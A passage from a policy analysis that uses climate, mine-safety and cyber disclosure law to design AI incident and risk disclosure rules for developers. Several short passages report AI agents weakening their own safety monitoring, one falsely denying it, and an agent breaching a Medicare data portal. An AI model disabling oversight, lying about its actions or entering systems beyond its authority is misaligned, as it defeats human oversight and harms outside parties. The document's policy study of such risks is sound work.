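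In 2022 the SEC proposed a detailed climate rule, arguing that investors needed more consistent and comparable information. The agency was in effect admitting that 12 years of guidance had not produced it. The proposal doesn't show whether the guidance changed what companies did about their emissions.

Europe provides more evidence on conduct, although researchers disagree about it. A 2014 EU directive required large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to describe their policies, results and risks relating to the environment, staff, human rights and corruption. The requirement began with the 2017 financial year. The directive set no compulsory indicators, and companies could leave information out if they explained why.

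Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that companies under the directive expanded their social and environmental activities, starting before the duty took effect. The increase came mainly from companies that had previously done and reported little. These companies may have expected their first report to embarrass them and used the time to start activities they could include. This would be a reason to leave a long gap between passing an AI disclosure law and requiring the first report. A researcher who measures changes only from the day the duty begins could also miss part of the effect.

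de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (2024), in *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed 358 European and 470 American companies from 2009 to 2020. Performance in Europe had been rising gradually for years, and it neither jumped after the directive nor rose faster than in the United States.

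De Villiers and colleagues trace the disagreement largely to Britain. British companies made up almost a third of the European sample in the earlier study, and Britain had passed other laws in the same years, including the Modern Slavery Act of 2015. De Villiers and colleagues left British companies out of their own sample. When they added those companies back, they found a weakly significant improvement in social performance but still none in environmental performance. The earlier study also had only one year of data from after the duty began. These are good reasons to doubt that the directive had a large lasting effect, but they don't refute the finding that companies acted early.

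De Villiers and colleagues blame the directive's lack of specific measures, outside checks and strong penalties. Tomar's results suggest that the lack of specific measures mattered most, because emissions fell under the American program even though it had no third-party verification and the EPA had not penalized anyone under it. The EPA did run electronic checks and had the power to fine. Given that fall in emissions, de Villiers and colleagues go too far when they conclude that disclosure mandates are "unlikely to successfully improve practice anywhere in the world".

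The most recent study, Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD*, published at the end of 2025, complicates the earlier findings. It compares physical quantities (emissions, water and waste) at European and American companies from 2010 to 2021. Ernst reports that the directive reduced total greenhouse gas emissions by 14–22%. The 14% seems to be a mistake, since it is based on the coefficient for Scope 1 alone. The coefficient for total emissions implies about 17%.

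If that is right, a loose narrative duty achieved twice as much as Britain's requirement to publish a figure, which is hard to believe. When a company had published no emissions, the database supplied a modelled estimate, which could easily miss a real change in conduct. Ernst adjusts for the difference in level between estimated and published data, but that can't recover a change missing from the estimates. Total emissions also showed no significant change in energy, materials and utilities, the three sectors with the highest emissions per company. The clearest falls were in finance and health care. An average finance company in the data emitted about 355,000 tonnes a year, against 13.6 million for an average energy company.

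*Measuring the impact of the transition to mandatory CSR reporting in Europe* found that the directive made reports longer, less biased and less alike, even though enforcement was weak. Requiring narrative disclosure therefore needn't produce identical text, but the evidence that it changes conduct is much less consistent than the evidence that requiring emissions figures does.

### How the cheap-talk index works

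The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which international financial regulators created in 2015, recommended that companies report on four subjects: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Many companies announced their support. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold used a language model, ClimateBERT, to test whether that support changed what companies disclosed.

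ClimateBERT is a version of BERT, an older language model, adapted to text about climate. Researchers train such a model on passages that people have already labelled, and it learns to label new ones in the same way. It can then go through thousands of reports and record which subjects each company covers and which it avoids.

Bingler and colleagues concluded that support for the TCFD was "mostly cheap talk". Many companies rearranged existing information to fit the recommended headings and favored the headings that required the least material disclosure. An AI developer could do the same by writing three pages on its safety committee and one sentence on its test results.

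Bingler, Kraus and colleagues later used the model to measure cheap talk in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index (*Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, 2024). The model identifies the climate commitments in a report and separates precise ones from imprecise ones. To give two invented examples, "We aim to be a leader in the transition to a greener economy" would count as imprecise, and "We will cut Scope 1 emissions by 30% between 2019 and 2030" as precise. The cheap-talk score is the share of commitments that are imprecise, so a company with 14 imprecise commitments out of 20 scores 70%.

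Among the climate initiatives examined, only targeted engagement, where investors press particular companies instead of inviting everyone to sign a general pledge, was associated with less cheap talk. This is a correlation, and investors may pick companies that were already likely to respond.

The index measures wording, so a precise promise lowers the score even if the company never intends to keep it. Most TCFD reporting in these years was voluntary, so the results show what companies write when they can choose their subjects. A compulsory list would remove some of that choice, but a company could still answer every item vaguely.

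### Where the climate laws stand

The United States and the European Union have both retreated from climate disclosure requirements. The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024, after dropping the proposed Scope 3 requirement and limiting Scope 1 and 2 reporting to larger companies for which the emissions are material. It suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits and stopped defending it in March 2025. That September, a federal appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC reconsidered the rule or resumed its defense, and the rule had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

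The EU replaced its 2014 directive with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, which added detailed, mandatory standards and covered far more companies. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the 2022 directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover.

California passed one law of each type in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to describe their climate-related financial risks. Business groups argue that both laws violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. In November 2025, a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of SB 261 while it considered the challenge, but let SB 253 go ahead. The state planned to collect the first emissions reports in August 2026.

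An interim order doesn't settle the constitutional question. But American courts have generally been more tolerant of laws that compel plain facts than of those that compel opinions, and a duty to discuss AI risk could face the same challenge as SB 261. A state legislature drafting such a duty would face less legal risk if it asked for counts and dates.

### What AI has in place of a tonne

Downar and colleagues explain that emissions are unusually easy to report because they are physical quantities, the scopes define which ones belong to a company, and CO2 equivalents combine different gases into one total. Outsiders can verify the result. The researchers contrast emissions with labor practices, which have no commonly accepted measure.

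AI risk is closer to labor practices. A leak of customer data and a model that helps somebody design a pathogen have no common unit, so they can't be added into a single total. Responsibility is also harder to divide. If a customer builds an agent on a developer's model and the agent breaks into another company's network, the developer and the customer could both report the incident, or neither could.

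Emissions also happen all year, while severe accidents are rare. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year and another has a 5% chance. After five years, the safer one has a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99^5) and the more dangerous one has a 77% chance (0.95^5). A count of catastrophes would therefore usually be zero for both.

Some narrower quantities do have units. Each can improve without the developer becoming safer:

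| Quantity | Possible unit | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Number of operations | It measures scale, and a smaller model may still be dangerous |
| Success of attacks on a model's safeguards | Percentage of a standard set of attacks | The developer can train the model on the known attacks |
| Safeguard bypasses by AI agents | Number per million sessions | Weaker monitoring finds fewer |
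| Outside testing before release | Testers' hours | The testers may have poor access, or the developer may ignore them |
| Time taken to fix serious flaws | Days | The developer may classify fewer flaws as serious |

Computing power is the AI measure most like emissions, because it is physical and can be totaled. That makes it useful for deciding which developers a law covers, but it is a poor measure of conduct, since a developer could double its spending on safety without changing the figure.

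The rate of safeguard bypasses is a better measure of conduct, provided that the developer also reports how thoroughly it checked for them. Suppose developers A and B each run 10 million agent sessions. A reviews half of them and finds 40 bypasses, while B reviews 5% and finds 10. B's published count is a quarter of A's, but if the reviewed sessions were a random sample and the reviewers missed nothing, A had about 80 bypasses in total and B had about 200. A rule that required only the count would reward B for reviewing fewer sessions. If the rule also required the number of sessions and the share reviewed, readers could work out the rate, much as Britain's emissions ratio lets them allow for a company's size.

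Developers will have to describe dangers that have never occurred in words rather than figures, but a disclosure rule can still require more than a general description of risks. For each danger, it could require a developer to name the tests it ran, the result it had decided beforehand would stop a release, the result it got and what it did next. Rivals could then compare these statements and investigators could check them.

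France faced a similar problem in 2015, when investors had no agreed way to measure a portfolio's effect on the climate. Its legislators left the choice of method open to encourage companies to compete in developing better ones. An AI rule could do the same for a few years. It would need to make each developer publish its method and recalculate the previous year's figure whenever the method changed. Otherwise, a developer could improve its reported results just by measuring differently.

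## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Annual figures and test results may reach readers months after something has gone wrong. A government can also require companies to report each incident as it happens, but it must then define which incidents count. It can require a report on every event of certain kinds, such as a death or a break-in to another company's network, or it can have companies report the incidents they judge material. American securities law has used the first approach for mine safety and the second for cyberattacks.

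### Mine safety: every event on a list

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator for the state, responded by adding a section on mine safety to that year's Dodd-Frank Act. The section requires mine owners that file with the SEC to list their serious safety citations, proposed penalties, related legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. American owners must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which is more serious than an ordinary citation.

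Owners must report all of this whether or not it is material. Berkshire Hathaway, an investment conglomerate, must report on several mines it owns through an electricity company, although a citation at one of them could hardly affect its share price.

The information was also already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine inspectorate, had published inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, typically within a day. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used this overlap to test whether repeating public information in a financial report changes conduct, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*. They compared mines owned by the 151 companies subject to the rule with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC, using data from 2002 to 2013.

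Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others. Injuries that caused at least a week's absence, permanent disability or death fell by 13%. Coal mines also produced 7.1% less coal per hour worked. The researchers assumed wages of $25 an hour and a coal price of $50 a ton, which makes labor about 12.5% of revenue. The lost productivity therefore cost roughly 0.9% of revenue (7.1% of 12.5%). This loss makes the safety gains more believable, because it suggests that owners gave up output to get them. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reports the same three effects.

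Minor citations fell along with serious ones, which suggests that inspectors were not downgrading serious violations at listed companies once those citations had to appear in financial reports. The disaster itself may also have alarmed listed owners more than private ones. But mines with listed and unlisted owners responded alike in 2006, when two accidents in West Virginia led Congress to pass a safety law for all mines. This makes the second explanation less likely, though it is only one earlier episode.

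### Why repeating a public fact could matter

The inspectorate's database was organized by mine and often listed a subsidiary or joint venture as the owner. To find a whole company's record, people had to work out which mines belonged to it, and might have had to ask the company. The new filings gave the total under the parent company's name. Senior executives also had to look at the record, because they certify the company's financial reports every quarter.

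Share prices offer some support for this explanation. Before the rule, an imminent danger order that appeared only on the government website had no detectable effect on the owner's share price over five trading days. After the rule, the price fell by an average of 0.70%. Share prices fell about 2% over two days with a company's first such 8-K and about 0.55% with later ones, which would make sense if investors learned of something they had missed from the first filing. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in quarters with a filing, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. Several of the price results are statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold, so the evidence that safety improved is stronger than the evidence for why.

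British companies' emissions also fell after the companies had to report totals that outsiders could already have calculated. An AI rule could therefore do some good by making developers repeat in their filings what courts, regulators or incident databases have already published about them.

Mine owners, however, had very little to decide, because federal inspectors determined whether a violation had occurred. They visited each surface mine at least twice a year and each underground mine at least four times. AI developers have no such inspectors and would have to find, classify and report incidents themselves, which gives them far more room to avoid a filing. The mine study also compared companies that had to report with companies that didn't, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out a materiality test.

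### Cyberattacks: only what the company finds material

The SEC's cybersecurity rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, and companies began filing under it in December 2023. A company must report a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company.

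The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. Suppose it discovers a break-in on the first Monday of the month and concludes on the third Monday that the break-in is material. Its filing is due that Friday, almost three weeks after the discovery. The SEC requires companies to assess materiality promptly but accepts that they need time to gather facts first.

Most early filers were quick. The law firm Debevoise (2024) found that companies using the new item in its first 100 days filed an average of 5.45 business days after detecting the incident. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BreachRx, an incident-response company, later put the average at about nine days. Both figures cover only incidents that companies chose to report.

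Some companies also used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found material. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) recounts that the SEC discouraged this in May 2024, pointing out that the item is titled "Material Cybersecurity Incidents". Companies then moved many of their filings to Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 under the voluntary item and 15 under the mandatory one.

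Later counts differ. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker* (2026) lists 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, based on Debevoise's records to May 2026. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, by the data vendor edgar.tools, lists 48 companies and 71 incidents under Item 1.05 by June 2026. Even 48 is a small fraction of the thousands of companies that the rule covers. According to Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared*, the consultancy FGS Global called the early filings "a trickle, not the flood" that many had expected.

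The chief executive of BreachRx told Cybersecurity Dive that the volume was "incredibly low" compared with the incidents on state data-breach websites. BreachRx has a commercial interest in more reporting, but the gap is what one would expect, because the two systems apply different triggers to some of the same attacks. State laws generally require notice when personal data has been exposed, whatever the cost to the company, and a breach that exposes thousands of people's records can be trivial to a large company's earnings.

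### What the cyber filings contained and changed

The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies from December 2023 to October 2024. It found that disclosed incidents had risen by 60% after the SEC's cyber rule, but that the filings gave few details, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). BreachRx found that fewer than one in five filings specified a material impact. Greenberg Traurig found that later filings included more detail about which systems and data an attack had affected, so disclosure seems to have improved with practice.

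The rule's clearest success is faster disclosure. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* found that companies became more likely to report a breach on Form 8-K after the rule, and that these filings revealed breaches much sooner than other channels did.

There is much less evidence that companies became more secure. The SEC's rule also requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) analyzed 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024 and found that their quality varied. According to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*, the requirement increased internal documentation and made cyber risks more visible to senior managers, but had no measurable effect on investors or analysts. Better records and more attention from executives may improve security,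 but companies could also do the paperwork without becoming more secure.

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (2022) compared job advertisements at companies that had suffered a breach with those at companies that had not. Breached companies recruited more security staff, but also more lawyers and public relations staff. Public scrutiny shifted their recruiting toward security staff. The study covers breaches in general and predates the SEC's rule, so it supports the idea that publicity can improve security but does not show that Item 1.05 did. A government could similarly track whether AI developers advertise for safety engineers or for communications managers after an incident.

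### How AI incidents appear in filings now

No American securities rule has a separate item for AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how many such incidents reach investors anyway. They took the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures drawn from media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. Most of the rest involved private companies, individuals or organizations they could not identify with confidence. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307.

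For each incident, the researchers searched the company's 8-Ks, 10-Ks and 10-Qs (quarterly reports) over the following 12 months. They read the passages they found in context and recorded the most specific disclosure:

| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
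| General risk language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Investors could trace at most seven incidents, because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three in the legal category. The general language covered both the technology involved and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. A filing could qualify, for example, by discussing driverless cars in general after a crash, or privacy after a chatbot leaked data.

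The researchers could have missed some obliquely worded disclosures. To check, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had counted as undisclosed and found no disclosures. That result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, they would have missed about 20 disclosures among the 300 incidents they counted as undisclosed, and companies would still have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

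Most of the seven involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow, the property company, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring item for Cruise, its driverless-car unit, after suspending Cruise's operations. Ordinary accounting rules would have brought sums like these to investors' attention whether or not AI was involved. Companies disclosed nothing more specific than general risk language about the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and the 57 errors by generative AI.

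Chincholikar and Chawla warn that none of this shows a breach of duty, because an incident can make the news without being material. They did not judge whether any company should have reported an incident. They also did not search earnings calls, press releases or company websites, where investors might have learned about some of the events. The researchers rated 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity, but companies specifically disclosed only two of the 42 severe ones, counting legal consequences. That is too few to show whether severity makes disclosure more likely, but it does show that a government can't assume harm to the public will appear in securities filings.

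### A proposed filing for AI incidents

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined the same gap by collecting the 8-Ks that did mention AI, and found 7,856 from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. The filings were overwhelmingly about business, such as licensing a model, buying computing power or announcing results, and rarely mentioned safety. Of the filings it could read, a small language model, GPT-5 nano, rated about two-thirds as positive in tone. That rating is a crude measure, because a negative filing may concern falling sales, but the pattern fits the results of the 307-incident study. The largest technology companies made few of these filings, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

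Strauss and colleagues propose a new 8-K item for AI incidents, modeled on Item 1.05. A company would file when an AI failure or change meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that requires the company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Changing a model would not by itself require a filing.

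The SEC would first publish guidance on what counts as material. The guidance could also list internal warning signs that should prompt a review, such as a jump in harmful outputs, more successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, or a weakening of the safeguards themselves. Someone at the company would then have to consider whether a filing was due, though the signs wouldn't automatically require one. This review may be the most useful part of the proposal for safety, because a developer has to measure harmful outputs to notice a jump in them.

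The case for such an item gets stronger if companies report less often. The SEC's proposal for half-yearly reporting would let a company file one interim report a year instead of three, as Debevoise (2026) explains. An incident in early January might then go unmentioned for more than six months unless the company had to file an 8-K. Strauss and colleagues argue that quarterly reports should be dropped only if the reporting of events is strengthened.

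Their proposal also depends on changing who has to file, because the new item would otherwise not reach developers that stay private. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the number of shareholders at which a company must report publicly from 500 to 2,000, with a separate limit of 500 for shareholders who don't meet a wealth or income test. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind it and cap how much a company can raise privately.

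Strauss and colleagues say that the cyber rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked", and that companies appear to be devoting more resources to security. The research offers better evidence that the rule sped up disclosure than that it improved security. A bigger problem is that their trigger for reporting would probably have covered few of the 307 incidents. Companies already disclosed those with large financial effects in their filings under existing rules. An AI item would give companies an obvious place to report such incidents and make them easier to find, but it would not cover a misinformation incident that cost Meta nothing. Strauss and colleagues chose this limit deliberately, because they prefer a test based on economic impact to one based on what a model can do.

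### False alarms, cost and legal caution

Objections to incident reporting apply to both kinds of trigger, though not equally. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, technology policy analyst Adam Thierer says that disclosure mandates can backfire or produce information that isn't very useful. Some cyber filings fit that description. Greenberg Traurig found that companies have reported an attack and later amended the filing to say that the attack had no material impact.

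False alarms make up a larger share of filings when serious incidents are a small share of the total. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 incidents in a year, of which 20 are serious. A broad rule that catches 18 of those, and also 5% of the 980 minor ones, would produce 67 filings. Nearly three-quarters of them, 49, would be about minor incidents. The developer would still have to investigate each one and pay lawyers to write it up.

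Thierer suggested focusing on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. His proposal is closer to a short list of events than to a materiality test, so his objection is a better argument against a broad list than a narrow one.

He also warned that reports could invite lawsuits. A representative of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied that a well-designed system reduces that risk, because a record of prompt reporting helps a company show in court that it acted reasonably, as it must. Whether the record helps or hurts a developer depends on how well the developer responded. Under a materiality test, a company worried about lawsuits can also delay the reporting deadline by taking longer to decide that an incident is material. This is harder to do when the law names the event and starts the clock at discovery.

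Early publication can cause harm. When the SEC adopted the cyber rule, Commissioner Mark Uyeda objected that one company's disclosure could raise fears of similar weaknesses at others, particularly if they shared a technology provider. This problem is acute for AI, because thousands of businesses may build on the same model. A public account of how an agent got past its safeguards could help attackers use the method elsewhere before the developer fixed the flaw.

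One answer is for developers to report incidents to an independent body before they tell investors. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making such reports mandatory for specified incidents, with a government agency as one possible recipient. State laws and the EU AI Act contain duties of this kind. But if the agency never publishes anything, customers and rivals can't respond. American factories made no detectable cuts in emissions while they reported only to the environmental regulator. A rule could require a confidential report within days and a public version once the developer has fixed the weakness or a set deadline has passed, whichever comes first.

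### OpenAI's published incidents and the Medicare breach

Some developers publish incidents without being legally required to. OpenAI had released 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

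These accounts contain the kind of detail that the 307-incident study almost never found in securities filings. They are also evidence that some developers will describe such events without being forced to. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, so readers can't tell whether the 19 cases were all of them or compare that number with another developer's.

A case in Australia most clearly shows the limits of letting companies decide when to report incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

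A rule like Item 1.05 might not have shortened that delay, even for a listed developer. If the effects were minor, the company could reasonably have found the breach immaterial, and the four-day filing period would never have started. A rule that listed "unauthorized access to an outside system by an AI agent" would have covered the breach. How much sooner Australia would have known depends on when OpenAI found out. The rule would also have to require notice to the system's owner, because a filing addressed to investors is a poor way to warn a health agency in Canberra.

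A listed-event rule has blind spots of its own. The table applies both triggers to four kinds of incident, assuming a list that covers unauthorized access, disabled safeguards and serious injury:

| Incident | Material to the company? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| A pricing algorithm loses $304 million | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into an outside system and does little damage | Probably not | Yes |
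| An agent switches off safety monitoring during internal use | Probably not | Yes |
| A costly type of failure that legislators did not foresee | Yes | No |

Neither trigger covers all four incidents, so a rule meant to protect both investors and the public needs both triggers. The list of reportable events should be short and limited to those that two engineers would classify the same way, and the deadline should run from discovery. Near misses such as the one in the third row matter most for preventing severe accidents, because they are far more common than the accidents themselves. They are also the easiest to overlook, so a developer should have to report how much of its agents' activity it monitored, as with counts of safeguard bypasses.

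## Making misleading statements costly: liability and enforcement

A company that plays down a danger in its filings is penalized only if someone can bring a case and win. Under American securities law, the SEC or the company's shareholders usually bring the case. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by omission. Shareholders who sue under it must show that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce separate laws against deceiving consumers.

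### The safe harbor and the long list of warnings

In the early 1990s, companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast turned out wrong. Congress responded in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 with a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which include management's plans as well as financial forecasts. The safe harbor mainly applies if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the outcome, or if shareholders fail to prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. Several appeals courts treat these as alternatives, so good enough warnings can protect a forecast that managers didn't believe.

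Suppose a developer writes, "We expect our next model to meet our safety standard before its release in June," and warns that its tests may miss dangerous behavior and that fixing a flaw may take longer than planned. If the model fails the standard and the share price falls, those warnings could defeat a shareholder lawsuit. The statement "Our current model resisted 98% of attacks in testing" would not be protected, because it describes a past result. The safe harbor also doesn't cover cases brought by the SEC or statements made in an initial public offering.

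Courts require more than boilerplate warnings. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), an appeals court found the company's warning too vague to protect it, although the company won on another ground. But in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), another appeals court held that a company that had warned of risks of similar significance need not have named the exact factor that made its forecast wrong.

Lawyers can't know which risk will end up in court, so they list as many as they can. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* describes well-drafted risk factors as a form of "free liability insurance". If a paragraph costs $1,000 to draft and has one chance in 5,000 of defeating a $50 million claim, it is worth $10,000 to the company on average, even if no investor learns anything from it. This calculation gives a company no reason to rank its risks or leave out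 trivial ones.

### Praise too vague to be false

Courts also dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We are deeply committed to developing AI safely" would probably qualify, but "No model is released until an outside team has tested it" would not, because a witness or a document could prove it false. A developer that wants to sound careful without taking a legal risk therefore has a reason to choose vague statements like the first.

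In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in a share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about how it was formed. A developer that wrote "We believe this model is safe to release" could be liable if it left out that its own safety team had objected. Liability would depend largely on what a reasonable investor would assume about the review behind that statement.

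A safety claim is easier to challenge when it includes a number. Massey Energy promoted its low reported injury rate to investors before the 2010 explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine. Shareholders alleged that the company had understated the rate. In 2012 a judge let the lawsuit go ahead, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the figure was false, but the case shows that investors can sue over claims about physical safety when a disaster also causes their shares to lose value.

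### Describing past events as possibilities

The leading case on risk warnings that present past events as hypothetical involves Google. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. It fixed the flaw without disclosing it publicly. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described privacy failures only as something that might happen.

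The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's share price fell. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that shareholders had a plausible claim. It was not persuaded by the company's argument that the repair had made the flaw irrelevant. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

The Facebook case went further. In early 2017, Facebook warned investors that outsiders might improperly obtain users' data, though it had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. The Ninth Circuit let the shareholders' claim proceed in 2023, holding that the warning could mislead even if Facebook did not then know of any such harm. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling, which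 left the decision standing in the Ninth Circuit. Courts elsewhere have taken narrower views. Facebook had already paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over similar wording, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The disagreement matters for AI because many of the incidents that worry safety researchers cause the developer no financial loss at first. If an agent breaks into an outside system but does little damage and causes no lost sales, a later warning that "our agents could gain unauthorized access to third-party systems" may mislead investors under the Ninth Circuit's view. If the warning were false only once the company knew its business would suffer, the same sentence would probably be safe. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many leading developers are based, though shareholders can sometimes sue elsewhere.

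Even under the stricter view, a lawyer can simply change "may experience" to "have experienced, and may continue to experience" and use the sentence every year. The sentence is then true, but readers still don't know whether the company had one minor incident or 400 serious ones. For readers to learn more, a disclosure rule would have to require companies to report the number, dates and type of incidents.

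White & Case expects the current SEC to bring fewer cases than it used to over disclosures that describe risks as hypothetical, but notes that shareholders still sue over them. Shareholders sue when they have lost money, so an AI incident that doesn't lower the share price is unlikely to lead to a case from either the SEC or shareholders.

### What the AI-washing cases were about

Most of the government's AI cases so far have been against companies that exaggerated what their products could do. The table lists some of the best-known. For the settled cases, the middle column gives the agency's account, which companies typically neither admit nor deny. For Nate and the 2026 trading platform, it gives allegations.

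| Case | Claim | The government's account | Outcome | What the claim concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had not used the data in this way | Settled for $225,000 | Capability |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support the claim | Settled for $175,000 | Capability |
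| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | It had not tested whether the output was as good | Settled for $193,000 | Capability |
| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners would detect all weapons | They missed some weapons and flagged harmless items | Settled without a payment; some schools could cancel contracts | Capability of a security product |
| IntelliVision (FTC, 2024) | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked evidence for this | Settled without a payment | Fairness |
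| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to step in on most orders | Settled without a penalty | Capability |
| Nate's founder (SEC and prosecutors, 2025) | Its shopping app completed purchases using AI | Contractors completed them by hand | Civil and criminal charges | Capability |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | A test on general text found 53% | Settled without a payment | Capability |
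| Crypto trading platform (SEC, 2026) | Its AI produced trading signals | The signals did not exist | Lawsuit filed | Capability |

None of these cases concerned whether a frontier model was dangerous or whether its developer had tested it properly. Evolv and IntelliVision came closest, because a scanner that misses a knife endangers people and biased facial recognition can harm those it misidentifies. But both cases were about how well the product did what it was sold to do.

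These claims were also comparatively easy to check. Investigators could count how often people took Presto's orders, and anyone could run human and machine writing through Workado's detector. There is no such test for a developer's claim that its model poses a low risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, because experts can disagree about the evidence and the developer holds most of it.

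Most defendants were small. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that the SEC had brought 23 AI-related actions in federal court since 2000. Only three involved public companies, all small. Most of the others concerned promotional schemes or stock market listings that never took place. The count covers only federal court, so it would omit settlements that the SEC reached through its own administrative process, such as those with Delphia and Global Predictions.

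The cases from late 2026 continue the pattern. In *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026), Romero describes SEC allegations that two shell companies impersonated real financial advisers, drew more than 300 investors into a fake AI trading platform and took $12.5 million. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports losses of more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes. If the allegations are true, these were ordinary frauds that used AI to attract investors. Stopping them protects investors but gives a frontier developer little reason to reword its safety claims.

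### Security, sustainability and aircraft safety

Some cases outside AI are closer to safety-washing because they concerned what a company did to control a risk. SolarWinds, whose network software many American government agencies used, disclosed in 2020 that hackers had inserted malicious code into its updates. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in 2023, alleging that they had publicly praised its security while employees privately documented serious weaknesses.

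In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He treated general praise in the company's press releases and blog posts as puffery, and found that its risk factors had warned adequately about cyberattacks. He also dismissed the claims about how SolarWinds had first described the attack to investors. The main surviving claim concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described specific password and access controls. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

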